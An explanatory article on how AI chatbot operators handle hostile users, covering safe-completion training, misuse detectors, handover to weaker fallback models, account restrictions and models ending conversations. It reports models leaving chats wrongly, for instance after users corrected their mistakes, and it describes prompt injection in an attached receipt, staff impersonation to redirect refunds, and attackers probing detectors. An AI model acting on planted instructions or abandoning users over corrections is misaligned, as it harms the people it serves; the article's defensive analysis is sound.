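| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| No figures, but safety standards and questions for a licensed supplier | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the formula multiplies the scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a dangerous answer. Unlike a system that only checks for correct refusals, it also rewards the model for doing better than a bare refusal. When the customer demands the manager's address, the shop would want the model to do more than refuse, and it could decline and tell him how to make a formal complaint.

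OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with another model grading the replies. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differed in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained a matched pair that differed only in the safety method. In that pair, safe-completion training improved safety when intent was unclear but made little difference on malicious requests overall. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers thought the additional failures were probably minor.

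The matched pair showed a larger gain in helpfulness. On malicious requests, the average score for safe replies rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1 and any reply with useful safety advice at least a 2. But on a separate sample of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, human reviewers found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful 53 percent of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30 percent of the time, with ties making up the rest. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's.

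When GPT-5 failed, its replies tended to be less harmful than o3's. Among its unsafe replies to prompts about dangerous biology, graders put 14.7 percent in the moderate or high harm categories, compared with 42.7 percent for o3. That makes sense if GPT-5 has learned to leave out detail even when it misjudges a request.

This is the best evidence so far that a single model can decline part of a request and help with the rest. However, it comes entirely from OpenAI, whose tests covered harmful requests involving illegal activity, erotic content, hate speech and private information, but had no category for users who insult the chatbot. The results therefore give stronger support for letting one model handle the customer's demand for an address than for letting it handle his abuse.

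Other researchers are also working on better refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that keeps a model's decision to refuse but steers the reply toward an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### OpenAI's written rules

A developer that relies on its model to deal with hostile users has to decide what the model should do. OpenAI has published some of its answers in its *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how its models should behave. The document sets limits that apply wherever people use the models, such as a ban on ever using them to help with acts of violence, terrorism or the creation of weapons of mass destruction.

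Some rules give way to what the user wants. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the policy against abuse has less authority than the hard limits, and a user's request to be roasted (mocked for fun) generally takes priority over it. A detector that looked only for insults would flag the exchange, even though the user had asked for them.

The policy that accompanied safe-completions is stricter about users who say they want to hurt someone. Normally the model may give a general overview of a sensitive subject, such as common car theft methods. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should disengage and refuse politely, even if it could safely give the same information to somebody else. A shop using such a model would still have to decide whether a customer who makes a threat gets his refund.

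Writing a rule down doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and introduces tests that measure how closely OpenAI's models follow it. A shop that adds its own instructions about abuse should test them too, preferably with long conversations, since a model may handle one insult well but not repeated insults.

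### One failure can defeat both jobs

The main objection to relying on a single model is that the same component both talks to the user and decides what is acceptable. Suppose a customer falsely claims to work for the shop and tells the chatbot to send a refund to a new account. If the model treats the claim as true, it will also classify the request as legitimate and send the money, whereas a separate check might still catch the mistake.

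Better training makes such failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The human reviewers in OpenAI's study rated about one in ten of GPT-5's replies unsafe. They used their own judgment and saw prompts chosen for their subject matter, so the figure is a poor guide to how often replies are unsafe in ordinary conversations. But it shows that a well-trained model can still produce failures that a second check could catch.

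A second check helps less if it fails on the same requests as the model. If a model gives an unsafe reply to 10 percent of hostile requests and a detector catches 80 percent of those replies, users receive unsafe replies to 2 percent of hostile requests. The real figure would probably be higher, because a well-trained model already handles the obvious attacks, and the subtle ones that get past it are also the hardest for a detector to recognize. The disagreement among the three detectors in Mehrabi and colleagues' test suggests choosing a detector that was not used to train the model, since one that was would be likely to miss the same attacks.

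Some checks don't need to interpret language. The shop's payment system could send refunds only to the account that paid for the order. That would stop both the customer posing as an employee and a prompt injection hidden in his receipt, even if either one fooled the model.

An outside detector is also easier to update. As Xu and colleagues pointed out, any improvement to a separate classifier can go straight into an existing chatbot. Staff who discover a new attack might add a rule against it the same day, while retraining the main model would take much longer and could change how it behaves elsewhere. The advantage of training is that it stays with the model, so nobody can remove it just by deleting a component.

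Many operators use both a trained model and a separate detector because their strengths complement each other. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short public account of the method, includes a diagram of GPT-5's safeguards that shows input analysis and content filtering alongside the shaping of the model's behavior. In a shop's chatbot, the trained model could handle swearing, complaints and requests it should only partly fulfill. The detector could then have a stricter threshold and step in only for serious cases.

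Adding the detector brings back the switch that a single model was supposed to avoid, because the operator needs something else to send whenever the detector blocks the trained model's reply.

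## The case for handing over to a less capable model

When a detector stops the main model, the operator can pass the request to a less capable one. Suppose a shop's web developer asks the company's assistant whether a flaw in the checkout page would let a stranger read other people's orders, and wants a working demonstration to show his manager. The detector can't distinguish him from an attacker, so it flags the request. A canned reply wouldn't help him, but a less capable model could explain the flaw, suggest a fix and draft a note to his manager, even if it refused to write the demonstration.

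An attacker who sent the same message as a legitimate user would get the same answer from the weaker model. That is acceptable if the weaker model is already sold to the public, because the attacker could have used it directly. The handover withholds only the extra help the main model could have given, which is what made its answer dangerous.

The handover also lets an operator use a more sensitive detector. Suppose the main model's answer is worth 1 to a harmless user, the weaker model's answer is worth 0.9, and an unhelpful canned reply is worth 0. A false positive then loses the user 0.1 with the handover and 1 with the canned reply. The operator could accept ten times as many false positives for the same total loss, and would catch more attacks. The 0.9 is invented, and the real figure is much lower in some subjects.

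Anthropic adopted this design in June 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Claude Mythos. When a detector stops Fable, a model from the less capable Opus line can answer instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company set the first detectors conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and expected them to catch some harmless requests.

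The first fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, was itself a strong model. *Behold Mythos!* (DeepLearning.AI) reports that it came second on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of many tests, four points behind Fable 5. Performance on harmless work still drops a little. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

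### Detectors that flag a subject

These detectors are triggered by risky subjects as well as by hostile intent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) divides biology requests into those that are clearly harmful, dual-use (usable for good or bad ends), very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. The detector is meant to stop the first two groups, but it also stops some of the very likely harmless requests as a safety margin.

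Anthropic's example of dual-use work is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask similar questions about such a substance, and a capable attacker would try to sound like the pharmacologist. Because Anthropic thinks one serious misuse could be catastrophic, it blocks the subject and accepts that many of the people it stops will be honest.

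Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked. An update in August 2026 let through many more everyday health and educational questions, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model. Anthropic argued that without a broad detector it would have had to hold the whole model back for weeks or months, even from people who never ask about biology.

The invented 0.9 also doesn't hold for the pharmacologist. His answer comes from a model that Anthropic chose because it is weaker in his subject, so he loses much of what he came for. In August Anthropic said that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. It has since opened a program where life science organizations can apply for looser safeguards.

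The refund customer's insults would probably trigger none of these detectors. Handing him over to a weaker model wouldn't help either, because answering an insult takes no dangerous capability, and the weaker model might be worse at sorting out his refund.

### From the flag to the answer

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes the cybersecurity check in Claude Opus 5, which has its own fallback. The check begins before the main model writes anything. A small program called a probe examines the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe runs on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the input and the output. Running this larger model only on suspicious requests presumably keeps the cost down.

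The detectors cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results, connected services and the assistant's stored memory of earlier chats, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A user can therefore set off a handover with a document they haven't read.

Whether the handover happens automatically depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, it is on by default. If a user turns it off, the conversation pauses after a block, and he can edit his message or send it to a weaker model himself. Companies that build their own products use an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another, and their developers must switch the handover on.

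According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a normal response with a marker that the model refused, and usually a category. The named categories cover cybersecurity, biology, work on competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. Because the response isn't an error, a shop that monitors only its error rate won't notice that the detector is blocking its customers' requests.

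The developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category, or name up to three models for the API to try in order. Each named model has to be on Anthropic's list of permitted fallbacks for the main model. Only a detector can trigger the handover, so if the main model itself declines a request, the API doesn't try another model.

Here is the web developer's request, sent to Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the only fallback. The token counts (a token is a word or part of one) come from Anthropic's sample response.

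```
1. Shop's assistant -> Fable 5     "Is this flaw exploitable?"
2. Detector fires                  category: cyber
3. Fable 5 stops                   535 tokens in,   0 out
4. Opus 4.8, same request          412 tokens in, 264 out
5. Reply to the shop               answered by: Opus 4.8
                                   marker: Fable 5 -> Opus 4.8, cyber
```

The shop's software makes one request and gets one reply, although the developer waits slightly longer because the reply can't start until Fable 5 has been stopped. Anthropic doesn't charge for a cyber block that comes before any output, so the shop pays only for Opus 4.8. It would have paid for both attempts if the block had been for biology. Anthropic measures few false positives in that category and charges for blocked requests to discourage people from probing the safeguards.

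If Opus 4.8 is also stopped, or is overloaded, the shop gets a refusal. If the handover succeeds, the developer's later messages normally go straight to Opus 4.8 for about an hour.

### When the detector fires in the middle of a reply

Many chatbots stream their replies, showing the text as the model writes it, so a detector that checks output may fire when the user has already read half the answer. If the shop's assistant streams, the text stays on the screen, the API inserts a marker, and the fallback model continues from the last words. If the assistant waits for complete replies, the API discards the partial reply and the fallback model starts again without seeing it. A developer who hasn't set up a fallback is supposed to discard the partial reply too.

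When the fallback model continues a streamed reply, it receives the main model's visible text but not its reasoning, the working notes that many current models produce before and during an answer. Most other models couldn't use those notes anyway. For example, only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read Fable 5.1's reasoning, and the API removes it for any other model. If Fable has written that a checkout page has a flaw on line 40, the fallback model receives that statement but not the analysis behind it, so it may repeat the analysis or contradict it.

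Tool calls need more care. A tool call is a structured instruction that a model writes for other software to carry out, such as issuing a refund. Suppose the detector fires while the model is writing this one:

```
{"order": 48213, "refund": 4
```

If a tool call is cut off after the 4 in a dollar amount, the full amount could be 4 dollars, 40 or 400. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) tells developers to remove such fragments because software can't parse them. It also tells them to remove the earlier model's reasoning, which will make the next request fail if left in. The fallback model can write a new tool call if the job still needs one.

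These rules also matter on the next turn, when the shop's software sends the conversation back to the API with the customer's new message. The software should keep the visible text and leave the handover marker in place, because the API uses the marker's position to check the reasoning around it. It should drop reasoning from before the handover, along with any tool calls meant for the shop's own systems. It can keep a web search that ran on Anthropic's servers if the result is there too.

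When Anthropic introduced the feature, it made an exception for requests in which a web search or code had already run on its servers. In those cases, according to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returned the refusal instead of trying another model, probably because a new attempt would repeat the work, and running code twice can do damage. The developer could ask for a credit and have the fallback model continue from the partial response, so the finished work wasn't lost. The current version of the document omits this rule, so a careful developer would prepare for the API either to return the refusal or to try another model.

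If the main model has already streamed the difficult part of a dangerous answer, a fallback model that continues the reply may be able to finish the easy part. How much this matters depends on how early the detector fires. An operator worried about it could turn off streaming for sensitive work, so that neither the fallback model nor the user sees the partial answer.

### Which model takes over

Anthropic chooses the fallback separately for each subject. The table shows where its apps send flagged requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) gives the routes for the newest model, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives those for the Opus models.

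| Flagged subject | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No handover |
| Building frontier language models | Not stated | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No handover |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Not stated | Accounts differ | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

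A model can be safe enough to serve as a fallback in one subject but too capable in another. Opus 5 can take over when Fable 5 is blocked from answering a biology request, because Anthropic judged its biological abilities to be well short of Fable 5's. But Anthropic thought Opus 5 had improved enough in cybersecurity that its risky requests in that subject should go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 was more capable in biology, so Anthropic gave it detectors similar to Fable 5's and made Opus 5 its fallback.

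Attempts to extract a model's reasoning are mostly a form of copying, in which someone collects its outputs to train another model. A fallback makes little sense for these attempts, because the fallback model can't reproduce the main model's reasoning and Anthropic would not want to give away the fallback model's reasoning either. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 lists them among the requests that may fall back, but its developer documentation recommends no fallback for them. Harmless users can also run into this block, for instance by asking the model to write out all its working in a set format. Anthropic advises them to ask for a short explanation instead.

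For people building frontier language models, the handover replaced a planned safeguard that would have made Fable 5 less effective without their knowledge. Thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic dropped the hidden safeguard within 48 hours.

### Two kinds of routing at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced a similar handover four months before Fable 5. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, a level at which its rules require extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords, so the rerouting mattered most for work that could be either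 attack or defense.

The rerouting was meant to slow down attackers without shutting out security professionals, who use many of the same techniques. Those who kept being rerouted could verify their identity to get the main model back. Some of the checks applied to whole accounts, though OpenAI planned to judge most requests individually. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so this pairing of models is best treated as its early 2026 design.

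ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations, by contrast, aims for more careful answers. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some of these conversations, such as those in which a user shows signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through a problem before it replies. A user whom the detector flags by mistake mainly waits longer for a reply.

An operator that wants both kinds of routing needs a detector with a separate label for distress. Otherwise, someone in distress who mentions poisons or weapons could be sent to the weaker model.

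### Whether the weaker model is weak enough

The security argument depends on the fallback model lacking the dangerous capability, but the fallback is sometimes nearly as capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) compares the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High. The two did equally well in professional "capture the flag" contests, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. On CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting weaknesses in web applications, the new model scored 90 percent and the old one 87 percent, a difference of about one challenge out of the 34 OpenAI ran.

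OpenAI rated the older model lower because it thought it less consistent over whole operations. Contests like these test single skills and could miss such a difference. OpenAI also had no firm proof that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous enough to be classified as High, and did so as a precaution. The fallback was GPT-5.2, which may have been weaker than GPT-5.2-Codex, the related model in the comparison. Even so, an attacker switched to a model nearly as good as GPT-5.2-Codex would have lost little on these two tests.

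The capability gap can also close as cheaper models improve. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which models try to rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3 percent. Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, found 78.3 percent by Anthropic's figures. If Anthropic had handed Fable 5.1's cyber requests to Opus 5.5 without safeguards, an attacker would have lost nothing by this measure. Anthropic still hands those requests to the older Opus 4.8, and an operator that copies the design should retest its own pair of models whenever either one changes.

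The fallback model also needs its own safeguards, because it will receive a disproportionate share of the worst requests. Opus 4.8 has safeguards that can block a request Fable has already failed to answer, but they may not be enough. According to paddo's reading of the technical report on Fable 5.1, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model. This shows that an attack can continue after the handover, though it doesn't prove that the fallback model is easier to break. If the detectors moved most hostile requests to it, most of the successes would happen there even if both models were equally robust.

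Older models may be easier to misuse in ways unrelated to the capability the operator wanted to remove, though the evidence is mixed. In its technical report on Mythos 5, Anthropic found the model roughly as resistant as Opus 4.8 to malicious attacks on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. But Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection, so a handover from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 might leave a user more exposed to hidden instructions. If a passage planted in the customer's courier receipt triggered the handover, the fallback model would read the same receipt.

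For a shop's chatbot, the dangerous capability is usually access to money and customer records. A weaker model with the same access can still send a refund to the wrong account. Anthropic's built-in handover lets the developer change the fallback model's speed, reasoning settings and output limits, but not remove its tools. A shop that wants a fallback without access to refunds would have to write that step itself. It would also lose Anthropic's credit for the cost of loading the conversation into a second model, because Bricken and colleagues explain that the credit applies only if the instructions, messages and tools are unchanged.

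## How long the fallback should last, and when to end the conversation

After the fallback handles a flagged message, the return rule determines what answers the next one. The fallback might cover only that message, the rest of the conversation, or the user's whole account. The operator can also end the chat permanently. A longer fallback gives an attacker fewer chances, but it is worse for an ordinary user whose message the detector flagged by mistake.

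### One message

Under the shortest rule, only the flagged message gets the fallback. If the refund customer calls the bot an idiot and then asks in his next message when his money will arrive, he gets a canned reply to the insult and a proper answer to the question. If the detector flags a customer by mistake, he loses one reply and can rephrase.

This works well when the detector reads only the latest message. Many detectors read more than that, because a language model keeps nothing between turns and the shop's software has to send it the whole conversation each time. If the fourth message triggered the detector, it is still there when the customer sends his fifth. With the chatbot's replies left out, the requests look like this:

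```
Turn 4            messages 1 2 3 4      detector fires on 4
Turn 5            messages 1 2 3 4 5    4 is still there: fires again
Turn 5, reset     messages 1 2 3 5      4 is gone: normal answer
```

Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, a guide for developers whose chatbots run on Claude 4 and later models, tells them to reset the context after a refusal, because otherwise the refusals will continue. They can remove the flagged turn, rephrase it or clear the whole history. The guide's sample code clears the whole history, which is simple to program, but the customer then has to explain the problem from the beginning.

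Removing one turn keeps the rest of the conversation but also deletes anything useful in that turn, such as an order number sent with the insult. A shop can avoid losing order numbers by saving them in its own records as they arrive. It also has to remove the text that triggered the detector. If that text is in the courier's receipt, deleting the customer's last message won't help while the receipt is still attached. If it is in the assistant's stored memory, even a new chat might trigger the detector again.

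A reset also weakens security by removing evidence. Some messages look like part of an attack only when read with earlier ones, so a detector without access to those may let them through.

### The rest of the conversation

An operator can instead leave the history alone and let the fallback continue. Anthropic's API does this with "sticky routing". When a fallback model takes over a conversation, the API stores that model's name with a hash of the conversation so far (a short code computed from the text). If a later request begins with the same conversation, the API sends it straight to the fallback model. This is meant to save money, since the detector would predictably stop the main model again on every turn and the customer could end up paying for the failed attempts.

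The API keeps this record for about an hour and applies it only within the organization that sent the request. The shop's other chats don't move to the weaker model, because the hash matches only this one. Editing the flagged message should change the hash and send the conversation to the main model again. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so the shop's software has to handle cases where the main model gets a message before the hour is up. In the June 2026 version, sticky routing didn't apply to streamed replies, so each new streamed turn went to the main model first.

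The drawback for the web developer who asked about the flaw in his checkout page is that Opus 4.8 also answers his next question in that chat, even if it is about fonts.

Anthropic's apps set no time limit on the fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the chat stays on the less capable model until the user picks the stronger one from a menu, which they can do at any time. The detector may fire again if the original request is still in the conversation, and Anthropic says that editing the message first often helps. An attacker can use the same menu, so the detector has to keep them off the stronger model by rereading the history.

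A rule that the user can't undo works better against attacks that build up over many messages. Under the one-message rule, an attacker whose attempt is blocked loses only one reply and learns which wording the detector catches. He can then rephrase the request and continue from where he was, with all the earlier answers still in the conversation. The crowdworkers who attacked chatbots for Xu and colleagues seemed to learn this way.

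Suppose an attacker needs five answers in one chat, each building on the last, and the detector flags half of his requests. It also flags 1 percent of messages from ordinary users, who send 12 per chat. The operator can choose how many flags it takes before the fallback covers the rest of the chat. Until then, each flag replaces only one reply with the fallback. If the flags are independent, the possible thresholds compare as follows.

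| Fallback covers the rest of the chat after | Ordinary chats affected | Attackers who get all five answers |
|---|---|---|
| The first flag | 11.4% | 3.1% |
| The second flag | 0.6% | 10.9% |
| The third flag | 0.02% | 22.7% |
| Never | 0% | 100%, after ten requests on average |

Waiting for a second flag spares nearly all ordinary users and still stops about nine attackers in ten. These numbers are invented, and a better detector would improve every row except the last, but waiting for the second flag will often be a good compromise. The count should go up only for new text. Otherwise, a detector that rereads the history will flag the old message again at the next turn, and a user who has done nothing new will reach the second flag.

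A rule that covers only one conversation also does little against an attacker who can collect his five answers in five separate chats. To stop him, the operator has to link the chats, usually through the attacker's account.

### The whole account

In early 2026, OpenAI could switch all of an account's requests in Codex, its programming assistant, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 until the user verified their identity. OpenAI recognized that this wouldn't suit everyone, so it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

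Account-level measures still exist, but one has become milder since then. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes extra safety checks that slow a reply and sometimes block it. An account that has recently sent many risky requests about cybersecurity or biology may get these checks on every request to the two larger models, even those about other subjects. The checks end after a while, but new risky activity extends them, so there is no fixed duration. Activity in Codex can also affect the same person's requests in ChatGPT.

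Under this rule, a wrongly flagged user still gets answers from the model he chose, but after a delay. If he is in a hurry, he can retry with a faster, less capable model. Reporting a mistake helps OpenAI improve the system but doesn't lift the checks immediately.

OpenAI is much stricter with its specialist security models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, it may revoke access altogether for seven days if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. A customer who thinks this is a mistake can ask support to restore access sooner.

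If a company attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may cut off access for only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the whole organization. If a security firm offered an assistant to 300 clients without identifiers, one client's behavior could stop the service for the other 299, and an attacker could cause that on purpose.

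OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from customers whose agreements say it won't retain their data, presumably because its staff can't read those conversations later.

Account rules need a high threshold because false positives accumulate. If a detector flags 1 percent of harmless messages at random, 63 percent of harmless users will have at least one flag after 100 messages. A rule that restricts accounts after one flag would soon affect most customers, which is a good reason to count repeated activity, as OpenAI does.

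In practice, false positives fall mostly on certain users. A detector for cyberattacks will rarely flag the refund customer, but it may flag a security tester every working day, because much of the tester's job resembles an attack. A threshold based on volume therefore penalizes the tester. OpenAI has acknowledged that restrictions of this kind have created friction for people working in good faith. An operator with an account rule needs a way for these users to regain access, such as an identity check, though this only helps those who are able and willing to pass it.

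### Ending the chat

Closing a conversation is the simplest way to stop an attack that depends on it. The shop no longer pays for a model's replies to insults, and the attacker loses the context they have built up.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is the best-known early case of a chatbot ending conversations. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, trace this behavior to an automated classifier and to instructions given to the model. One instruction told it to end the conversation whenever it was in "a confrontation, stress, or tension" with the user. A customer angry about the chatbot's own mistake would meet that condition. Users complained that Bing ended chats too often, and Ensign and colleagues think this was probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial replies.

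In February 2023 Microsoft also limited the length of every chat, hostile or not. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a maximum of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. It also said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

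A turn limit stops every attack that needs more turns than it allows, and it needs no detector. But it cuts off every ordinary user whose problem takes more turns, too. Four days after introducing its limits, Microsoft said in a post quoted by TipRanks that it had acted on "a handful of cases" and that many users wanted longer chats back. It raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day, and later to 10 and 120.

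*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes a much narrower version. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two models in its consumer apps the ability to end conversations. Claude may do so only as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks it to. Ensign and colleagues report that Claude's instructions that summer also required it to give a clear warning first. Users who asked to end a conversation had to confirm that they understood this was permanent.

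Claude is not supposed to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. Ending the chat would remove a chance to direct the user to help. A shop that copies the feature should also copy this exception, even though its chatbot will then stay in some very unpleasant conversations.

Once a chat has ended, the user can't send another message in it, but he can start a new one immediately, and his other chats are unaffected. He can also edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch. The branch leaves out the exchanges that led to the ending, so it works like a context reset. Anthropic allowed this kind of editing so that people wouldn't lose long conversations that mattered to them.

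The feature is therefore a weak barrier against a determined attacker, who can just open a new chat. Anthropic introduced it mainly to protect the model's possible welfare. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake, but wants to take precautions that require little effort in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks, a pattern of what Anthropic calls "apparent distress" when users sought harmful content, and a tendency to end such conversations when it could.

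The argument depends on the precaution doing little harm to users. If models have no welfare, ending a chat doesn't benefit them and only inconveniences the user. The inconvenience is small if the user can open a new chat at once and the chatbot rarely ends chats wrongly. It would be greater at the shop if closing the chat also cancelled the refund request, so the shop should keep the request open in its own system and give the customer a reference number.

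### Which conversations models leave

Ensign and colleagues tested how often models leave a conversation when they can. A model could leave by using a tool, by writing a particular phrase, or by saying so when asked separately whether it wanted to leave. Three openly available models answered the user messages in two collections of real chatbot conversations. They left between 0.28 and 32 percent of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

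The true rates are probably lower. The transcripts contained another model's replies, which for unknown reasons made exits up to four times as common. When the researchers used the separate question, about 22 percent of the exits were false. After correcting for both problems, they estimated a range of 0.06 to 7 percent. An operator with 100,000 conversations a day could have 60 to 7,000 of them end this way, so it would have to test its own model before turning on such a feature.

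The researchers also used a language model to generate 1,630 messages, curated them by hand, and tested a wider range of models on them. About nine in ten messages asked for something harmful. The median exit rate was 1.7 percent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 percent for Anthropic's and 3.9 percent for openly available ones, but individual models differed substantially. Each test was a single message, so the tests didn't cover users who become more abusive over time.

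Guey and colleagues tested this, although their models could only announce an ending. In 384 escalating conversations across eight models, there were no unconditional endings in the first three turns, four at the fourth turn and 62 at the fifth. They also ran a smaller set of conversations in which the user stayed frustrated but never insulted the model. On the tasks common to both sets, models announced an ending in 1 of 64 frustrated conversations and 11 of 96 abusive ones. The two sets also differed in other ways, but this is a hopeful sign for the refund customer, who was frustrated for some time before he became abusive.

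Leaving a conversation is a separate behavior from refusing a request. When Ensign and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules, on two small models, the jailbreaks tended to make the models refuse less and leave more. With some jailbreaks, a model would comply but also leave if it could in up to an estimated 34 percent of cases, compared with at most 2 percent normally. An operator might therefore treat attempts to leave as an extra sign of a jailbreak, for example by having staff review any chat that the model tried to end. Nobody seems to have tested this on a large current model.

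The main objection to letting models leave conversations is that they sometimes leave for bad reasons. Ensign and colleagues examined 8,319 conversations that one of the small models, Qwen2.5-7B, had left. Many involved abuse or harmful requests, but the model also left after users correctly pointed out its mistakes. Its stated reason in those cases was a loss of trust in its own accuracy. The researchers caution that such explanations can be unreliable. Whatever the cause, a chatbot should not end a conversation because a customer corrected a wrong delivery date.

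Strong emotion could have the same effect. Models sometimes ended the conversation when users wrote in capital letters, discussed their mental health or merely complained about writer's block. They also ended conversations about normal bodily functions, which could make users feel ashamed of asking.

It is also unclear how far a model's choice to leave a conversation reflects a stable preference. The messages that prompted a model to leave changed substantially depending on how the researchers offered the exit. They reply that human preferences also shift with the wording of a question, so they don't think the inconsistency makes the models' preferences unimportant. Still, it makes leaving weaker evidence of what a model wants, and the welfare case relies on that evidence.

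Strict conditions for ending a conversation, like Anthropic's, reduce wrongful exits, but Ensign and colleagues worry that allowing exits only as a "last resort" may also prevent some that matter. They point to time-outs as a middle course. Auren, a subscription app for personal growth built on Claude, lets the model block a user for a period it chooses. The blocks get longer after repeated or very serious abuse and can become permanent. They apply to all of the user's chats, but an operator could limit them to one chat.

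The researchers also suggest letting the model withhold replies without closing the chat. The refund customer could then send three more insults, get no reply, and still have the chatbot available when he asked about his money.

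## What ordinary users gain and lose

The main argument for a separate fallback is that the operator can restrict only the conversations its detector flags and keep the rest quick and generous. Without a fallback, a shop has to make its chatbot careful with everybody. The chatbot might demand an emailed code before every refund, or decline any question that mentions passwords.

Whether ordinary users come out ahead depends on how often the detector is wrong about them and how much each mistake costs. Suppose that blanket caution takes away 2 percent of the service's value for every user, and that a user whom the detector redirects by mistake loses 60 percent. If the detector wrongly flags a share *f* of ordinary users, their average losses are:

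```
Blanket caution    2%
Separation         f x 60%
Equal when         f = 2 / 60 = 3.3%
```

Separation is better on average as long as the detector flags fewer than about 3.3 percent of ordinary users. If it flags 1 percent, their average loss is 0.6 percent. If it flags 5 percent, their average loss is 3 percent, and the shop would do better to be careful with everyone. These figures are invented, and the break-even point depends heavily on the fallback. If wrongly flagged users got a capable fallback model and lost only 10 percent, separation would be better as long as the detector flagged fewer than a fifth of ordinary users.

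A small average loss can fall entirely on a small group of users. Suppose one user in a hundred is a security tester, and the detector flags half of the testers' conversations and nobody else's. The average loss across all users is 0.3 percent, but the testers lose 30 percent. They would be much better off with blanket caution, even though separation is better for users as a whole.

The calculation also leaves out some loss of privacy for users who never trigger a fallback. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to require 30-day storage of all business customers' traffic with the model, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. The company promised not to train new models on the data and to log any staff access to it.

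### Why most redirected users may be innocent

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, 0.5 percent of them hostile. Its detector catches 95 percent of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Ordinary | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,700 | 985,300 | 1,000,000 |

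About two in three redirected users did nothing wrong, even though the detector correctly classifies 99 percent of ordinary conversations. Catching 99 percent of hostile conversations would lower that share only from 68 to 67 percent. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations instead of 1 percent, it would redirect 995 innocent users, or about one in six of all redirected users.

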